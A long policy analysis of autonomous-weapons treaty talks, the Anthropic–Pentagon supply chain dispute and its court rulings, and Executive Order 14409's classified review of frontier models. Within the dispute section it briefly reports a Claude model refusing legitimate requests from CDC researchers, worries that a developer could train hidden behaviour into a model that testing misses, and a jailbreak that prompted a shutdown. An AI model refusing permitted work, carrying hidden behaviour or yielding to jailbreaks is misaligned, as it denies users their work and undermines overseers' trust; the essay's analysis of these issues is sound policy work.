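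Most governments support the general idea. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states on the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These votes are not binding, so a government can vote in favour without changing its plans. The detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

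### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference. Many supporters of a treaty had hoped the conference would start formal negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. An expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement, but had not decided whether the agreement would be legally binding.

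Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), which also reports complaints from human rights groups. The talks ran past four in the morning on 21 November.

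The parties agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument over the next two years and recommend whether to make it binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of Stop Killer Robots, complained of "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

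Nakamitsu has a point, because the parties have moved from discussion to drafting. But the states that refused a binding treaty in November can refuse again in 2028. A shared text might still be useful if it contained requirements that armies already accept, such as testing weapons in realistic conditions and letting operators shut them down. If Congress passed the Senate's safeguards, American diplomats could offer them in Geneva without asking the Pentagon to give up anything new.

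Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Campaigners used such talks to get treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the convention could still discourage the use of these weapons and influence companies that sell to several countries, but members might leave just when they came under threat.

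### The military case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that it would restrain only the states that obey it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. A country could sign the treaty, keep a person at the controls in peacetime and switch to autonomous attacks when war began. Russia's conduct in Geneva gives the United States little reason to expect cooperation.

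Supporters reply that a rule can be useful without perfect inspection. In 1995 the convention's parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and the United States later joined. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons help them when the enemy jams their radio links. The UN human rights office makes an argument better suited to military audiences, warning that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. The United States would lose more than most countries if such weapons became cheap and common.

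Another objection is that people are too slow to stop missiles or large numbers of drones. This is true of some attacks, and a treaty that required human approval for every shot would leave ships and bases exposed. Stop Killer Robots does not ask for that requirement. It wants to ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and a system that shoots down drones need not do either.

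American officials have also argued that autonomous weapons could make attacks more precise. A machine does not get tired or take revenge, and it could wait for a clearer view where a frightened soldier would fire. Critics answer that identifying a target is only part of the decision, because the law of war also requires an attacker to weigh the military gain against harm to civilians, which depends on the purpose of the attack and on who is nearby. Evidence from actual wars is thin because, as Anews notes, public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

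Ukraine's position is awkward for opponents of a treaty. It is fighting a much larger army and relies heavily on drones, but LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Ukraine may have taken this position for diplomatic reasons, since it has a strong incentive to side with Russia's critics, but its position at least suggests that a country can depend on drones without ruling out limits on autonomous ones.

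The argument about adversaries is strongest against a total ban, under which a country would give up useful defences in return for promises that nobody could check. It is weaker against a ban limited to weapons that target people, though a military that expects its enemies to use such weapons will want to keep the option of using them too.

### One clause and a drone interceptor

A drone interceptor shows what "appropriate levels of human judgment" might require in practice. Suppose a base defends itself with small interceptors that chase and destroy attacking drones. Its radar detects the drones 6 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, so they will arrive in 120 seconds. If an interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach its target, the defenders must launch it within 80 seconds of detection.

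An operator who takes 10 seconds to check each drone can approve eight launches in 80 seconds. In that time, three operators could handle an attack by 20 drones, but an attack by 200 would require 25 operators. If the radar detected the drones only 3 kilometres away, the defenders would have 20 seconds, and even 20 drones would require ten operators. Human approval of each shot is therefore practical only against small attacks detected early. These numbers are invented, but a test on a real system could provide measured ones.

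The Senate's more detailed requirements are easier than the phrase itself to apply to the interceptor, though each leaves something for the Pentagon to decide.

| Senate requirement | What it could mean for the interceptor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision | An operator watches each interception on a screen | How many interceptors one person may supervise |
| A way to intervene or stop | The operator can call off an interceptor in flight | What happens if the enemy jams the signal |
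| Fail-safe and manual control | An interceptor that loses contact breaks off its attack | Whether this lets the enemy defeat it by jamming |
| Monitoring data | The screen shows why the system considers an object hostile | How much a person can read in a few seconds |
| Records of target selection | The system stores its sensor data and reasons | Whether anyone can interpret a neural network's reasons |
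| Realistic testing | Testers use decoys, jamming and friendly aircraft | How many errors are acceptable |

Supervision alone would not be enough. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The crews were supervising a system that was usually right, and they had a few seconds to decide whether to override it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

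The risk also builds up over time. If 50 friendly aircraft a month pass the base while the interceptors are on automatic, and the system mistakes one in 1,000 for a drone, it has about a 45% chance of attacking at least one of them within a year (1 − 0.999^600). As with the nuclear classifier, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the error rate was no higher than that. A testing office that had lost two-thirds of its budget would struggle to do this for every new system.

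Under a sensible reading of the clause, the commander would therefore turn on automatic mode only during an attack, in a marked area and for a limited time. The interceptors would attack only objects with the size and speed of a small drone, and a person would have to approve any shot at something that might carry a crew. Operators would train on false alarms as well as real attacks, to get used to overruling the system. This would still be an autonomous weapon, but people would have made the important choices before it launched.

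Neither the directive nor the Senate text clearly requires any of these limits. A commander could leave automatic mode on for a month in busy airspace and argue that this was appropriate, and the senior reviewers might agree. Congress could reduce the problem without banning the interceptor by requiring the Pentagon to set a maximum area, duration and error rate for each autonomous weapon and report them to the armed services committees.

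The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would probably also allow the interceptor, with restrictions, because its targets are drones. A software update might let the same aircraft chase soldiers on foot. The Senate text would permit that use if the Pentagon considered the level of human judgment appropriate and the weapon passed its reviews. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC would ban it however well it worked.

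## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Senate's proposed limits on military AI resemble limits that Anthropic had already tried to set by contract. In February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from defence work. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

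In early December 2026 the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its supply chain. Anthropic's refusal had helped put both uses on Congress's agenda, but there was no public sign that it had changed how the military used AI.

### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the clearance needed to support classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's main AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200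 million.

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for these customers. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not enforce the policy technically, so it had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

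In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. The Pentagon insisted that it and its contractors be free to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Hegseth's January memo made "any lawful use" compulsory, which left Michael little room to compromise.

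The argument had also become public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon was unlikely to want to force a supplier it considered dangerous to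 keep supplying it.

Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with a defence contract from renting servers to Anthropic.

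Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic on its nuclear weapons filter, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and it sent the company stop-work orders.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, justifying the decision with a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, that it had sought a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

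According to Lawfare, Congress wrote the older of the two laws, section 3252 of Title 10, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. He must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain this to Congress. The law does not let him ban the supplier from other agencies or forbid defence contractors to deal with it on unrelated work. Just Security, a law and policy publication, pointed out that Hegseth's statements went far beyond this authority. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported his wider boycott.

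The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers to executive agencies generally. A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under this act and must file directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, according to Lawfare. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
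| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims: that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process, misused section 3252, and ordered agencies, without legal authority, to cut ties with it. Anthropic lost the fifth claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Some agencies also escaped liability because they had taken no final action or had not taken part.

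Judge Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had instead argued openly over a contract. She found no reason to suspect that the company would turn to sabotage, and thought that treating a stubborn supplier as an adversary would leave the statute with no real limits.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he described only the risk from updated models. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings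 are opaque, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He did not discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while he was negotiating the contract.

The free speech claim depended on whether the government would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused in private. The government said it would have. Lin disagreed, because the Pentagon had accepted the two prohibitions for two years while praising Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in his post, and Hegseth attacked its rhetoric and ideology in his. In his memo, Michael also listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the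 reasons the risk had grown.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic's public criticism influenced the punishment, but weaker evidence that it was the decisive cause, because Hegseth's ultimatum concerned the contract and he had said he would act only if Anthropic refused his terms. The breadth of the measures supports Lin's view more clearly, because a fear of sabotaged military software cannot explain why Trump ordered agencies with no part in national security, such as the housing finance regulator, to stop using Claude.

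### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

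Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. They found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Their reasoning depends on reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a supplier can create a covered risk without intending harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic had enough influence over Claude because it trains the model and can supply new versions.

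The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the judges found persuasive. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle.

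Lin had found both kinds of incident much less worrying. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, and were using the commercial version of Claude, which has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. By her account of the military incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned a use of Claude, and Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon's interpretation was reasonable, not whether it was the best one.

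Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act requires the same malicious intent as section 3252, so the Pentagon could not use it against Anthropic.

The two rulings on the statutes are compatible, because the D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. But the D.C. Circuit rejected the constitutional claims of retaliation and unfair process that Lin had accepted. The courts may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin considered the President's order and Hegseth's boycott as well as a designation, whereas the D.C. Circuit considered a separate designation, a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Even so, the same official made both designations on the same day, largely on the basis of the same memo.

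Anthropic's victory in California therefore only partly protects it. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for unrelated business. But contractors that build Claude into products for the Pentagon still risk breaking their contracts.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also wrote in the petition that a law aimed at hostile foreign actors would now presumptively reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

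Anthropic also objected to the judges' reason for excusing the Pentagon's failure to give it notice and a chance to respond. The judges had called the failure harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's mind. By that reasoning, an official who has already decided has less need to follow the procedure than one who is undecided.

The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. By early December, the court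 had announced no decision on the petition.

### The argument for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

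According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. This would be absurd in an emergency, such as a drone attack that leaves a commander only seconds to respond. But offering exceptions was more flexible than an absolute ban, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked to approve operations in general. It also could not have enforced a veto, because it could not watch the military's use of Claude or switch the model off.

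The government's other concern was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgements into a future model. Testing might not reveal this. If a model misbehaved on one relevant prompt in 10,000, testers who tried 3,000 prompts would have only about a 26% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^3000). AI safety researchers also worry about models with hidden behaviour. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that AFPI used this worry against Anthropic in November, pointing to the company's own warnings about frontier models.

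This concern is partly justified, because safety training does put a developer's judgements into its product. An officer who needs an answer could see a refusal as a defect, even if Anthropic considers it a safeguard. But all developers, including those the Pentagon prefers, build their judgements into their products. Officials worried about hidden behaviour need better tests for all suppliers, because excluding Anthropic does not check its rivals' models.

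### The argument for Anthropic

Anthropic based its case against autonomous weapons on reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He presented the limits as advice from the people who knew how the models fail, and accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The Pentagon can reply that it already tests autonomous weapons and would reject an unreliable one. If its testing works, the prohibition adds little. But a supplier has reason to doubt that the tests will happen, and so to insist on its own limit, because the testing office faces proposed cuts and the Barrier Removal Board can waive internal rules.

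Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with the technology. Suppose officials can lawfully obtain people's location records, purchases and social media posts, and an investigator needs two days to turn one person's data into a profile. Profiling a million people would take about 8,700 investigators a year, at 230 working days each. A language model could do most of this work quickly and cheaply. The cost of labour used to limit such surveillance even where the law did not, so a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not restore that protection. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

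Better models would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, because a sufficiently reliable system might identify targets more accurately than a soldier. But they would also make mass surveillance more intrusive, which would strengthen the company's objection to it. Anthropic could therefore reasonably agree to review its limit on weapons as test results improve, but would need Congress to change the law before dropping its limit on surveillance.

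Anthropic has taken its complaint to Congress, as critics can fairly say it should, but new laws take years and the Pentagon wanted an answer within three days. A company that signed while waiting for Congress would have had no further say in the meantime.

### Limits, choice of supplier and punishment

In much of the public argument, people failed to distinguish three questions: whether a supplier may set limits on how the military uses its product, whether the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing its terms.

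A supplier may set limits on how the Pentagon uses its products. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, and neither court held that proposing them was illegal. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes setting such limits riskier, because the Pentagon can now cite them as a reason to exclude a supplier that trains its own models.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Lin's injunction left it free to do so. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The Pentagon's best reason for going further is that Claude may be inside products it buys from other companies. If a contractor uses Claude to write targeting software, the Pentagon could end its own agreement with Anthropic and still depend on the model. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned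 this problem in his memo and that the Pentagon can already exclude subcontractors under ordinary procurement rules.

The courts disagreed over whether the government may punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Lin saw the government's actions as a campaign to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit saw them as a reasonable attempt to manage a risk. A good way to judge each measure is to ask whether it would still make sense if Anthropic had said nothing in public. An order to keep Claude out of weapons software might, but the wider boycott would not, because it would have punished companies for dealings with Anthropic unrelated to the military.

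Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He never invoked the Act, so no court has decided whether he could use it this way.

### What rival developers did

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. As the head of a competitor, he was not a neutral judge of the contract. Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, a technical safeguard can in principle stop a prohibited request as someone makes it. Its value depends on what it blocks and whether the Pentagon can turn it off.

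The Pentagon had already planned to use xAI's Grok on classified networks. Hegseth's claim that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that they accepted "any lawful use" without a public dispute, though he had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look isolated.

Competition limits what one company can achieve by refusing. If another developer offers a similar model without the two prohibitions, the Pentagon can carry on with the same plans. If that model is less reliable than Anthropic's, the refusal could make an autonomous weapon more dangerous. The case for refusing anyway is that it makes the risk public and gives other developers a precedent to follow. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

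### Who intervened

Groups that seldom agree supported Anthropic. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued for an early halt to the designation, and the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined a brief on free speech. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians also backed Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, filed a brief with several technology writers and policy analysts. AFPI was the only outside group to file a brief for the government before the September ruling.

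The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey of national security practitioners, filed a joint brief with Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that in October Panetta and other former officials supported a rehearing, arguing that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI. This argument probably suited a security audience better than one about the dangers of AI, because it presented a supplier's independence as a national advantage.

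The best-known safety nonprofits were less visible. Clearinghouse's list of D.C. Circuit filings up to August contains no brief from the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or METR. They may have thought civil liberties lawyers were better placed to argue the case, and some may not have wanted to defend a company they also criticise. Research groups that brief the Pentagon had a further reason to stay out. The defence of Anthropic's limits in court therefore rested mostly on free speech and procurement law arguments, which would equally protect a supplier that wanted fewer safeguards.

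### What the refusal changed

The military kept using Claude after the break, including to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth's announcement had required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Removing software in the middle of a war is difficult, so continued use does not prove that the Pentagon's fears were insincere. But if officials expected Anthropic to sabotage operations, they took a considerable risk by relying on Claude during the war. The government also kept discussing cooperation over Anthropic's later Mythos model, which Lin counted as further evidence against those fears.

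By November the Pentagon had apparently stopped using Claude for combat. Asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon used the model at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer did not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, describing much broader limits than the two prohibitions over which the talks had broken down.

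None of this shows that Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it planned to use Claude for either, so the lack of visible change is weak evidence for or against an effect. The Pentagon lost access to one model for some purposes and could use other models instead.

Contract terms have not moved in Anthropic's favour either. "Any lawful use" remains Pentagon policy. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides were close to agreeing on wording even after the public break, but they did not sign an agreement. Other suppliers have since learned that the Pentagon may treat a refusal as a security risk and that an appeals court may uphold this.

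The refusal had more effect in Congress, where the Senate's draft defence bill would limit both of the uses that Anthropic prohibited. If these limits became law, the Pentagon would have to respect them even under "any lawful use" terms. They would achieve more than Anthropic's contract could, because they would apply to every company's models. The bill had not become law by early December.

Anthropic has survived the dispute comfortably. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a civilian government contract. Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage. The company raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon agreement was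 worth at most $200 million, about a quarter of 1% of that sum. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

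## Classified review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, while suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous to release to the public. The company said the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine such models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

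Safety organisations had for years asked governments to test models before release. The order partly meets that request through the security services, but the review is voluntary, covers only cyber capabilities and does not mention loss of control. The White House finished the detailed rules in August. It had not published them by mid-October, and there was no sign in early December that it had since.

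### Why one model prompted an order

Almost every large program contains flaws, and some of them let an outsider read private data or take over the machine. Finding such a flaw can take a specialist weeks. A model that finds them quickly helps defenders fix them, but it also helps attackers use them before the fixes reach everyone. It therefore matters a lot who gets the model first.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. This delayed the problem, but one company's restraint could not contain it. *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities, and estimated that China was about seven or eight months behind.

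The administration was already moving towards more testing. In early May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month Trump declined to sign a first version of the executive order after Sacks and Zuckerberg lobbied against it.

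According to a commentator in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the version Trump signed was almost the same, except that the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. The commentator, who thought the order was a mistake, called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration. This is one observer's reading of a leaked draft, but it suggests that officials who wanted testing had recovered most of what they lost in May.

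### What Section 3 says

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are above it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only advises on the design.

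The same departments had to write a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order does not define a trusted partner. It says only that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

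Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, who then receive it before the public does. Many summaries instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. A developer that used every step might give the model to the NSA in April, to a few banks and power companies in May, and to everyone in June. The order does not say how long the partners should have the model before the public does.

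The order does not say what happens if the tests go badly. It gives the government no power to delay the release and does not require the developer to fix what the testers find. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Federal Register copy, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the same wording. The order therefore creates no licensing requirement, and reports that call the review mandatory are wrong about the text. Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement by executive order without a statute, and the order does not invoke one.

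Thirty days is also a short time for serious testing. A memo by a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 20 to 30 staff-years, or roughly one staff-year each. If a staff-year is 230 working days and a 30-day window contains about 21 of them, each evaluation needs about 11 people working full time. A team of 25 could test two models at once, but would struggle if three companies submitted models in the same month. IAPS researcher Theo Bearman notes that outside testers who work with AI companies have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time they were given (Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*).

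### A voluntary review and a forced shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, the successor to the preview model, and Fable 5, a publicly available version with safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the decision, saying officials had reacted to a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's safeguards in some cases. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

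OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June it instead released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". In July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only, because no developer could ignore what had happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The two think tanks agree on little else about this administration, which makes their shared conclusion somewhat more credible.

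Their argument conflates the order with other government actions. The export controls did not come from Executive Order 14409, and in June the framework did not yet exist. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the shutdown followed a jailbreak disclosure, apparently from Amazon, and was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold. A working framework might have prevented the shutdown. The legal basis for the controls was also weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit, and notes that the category that would have covered model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had dropped in 2025.

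No developer is publicly known to have declined the review and then released a powerful model, so it is unclear whether the government would retaliate. On the evidence so far, the order leaves developers free to refuse, but the government's conduct in June gave them a strong reason not to. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects some pressure even without threats, because companies that stay out of a voluntary scheme look careless once most large companies have joined.

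This result is awkward for the many safety organisations that wanted a government able to stop a dangerous release. In June the government showed that it could, but it acted without a published standard and against a company it was already fighting in court. Outsiders could not tell whether it acted because of the danger or because of its dispute with the company.

### Did officials tell CAISI to stop publishing?

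Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some reports say the order itself silenced CAISI, a claim that comes from the Journal's report. The order does not mention CAISI or the publication of its findings.

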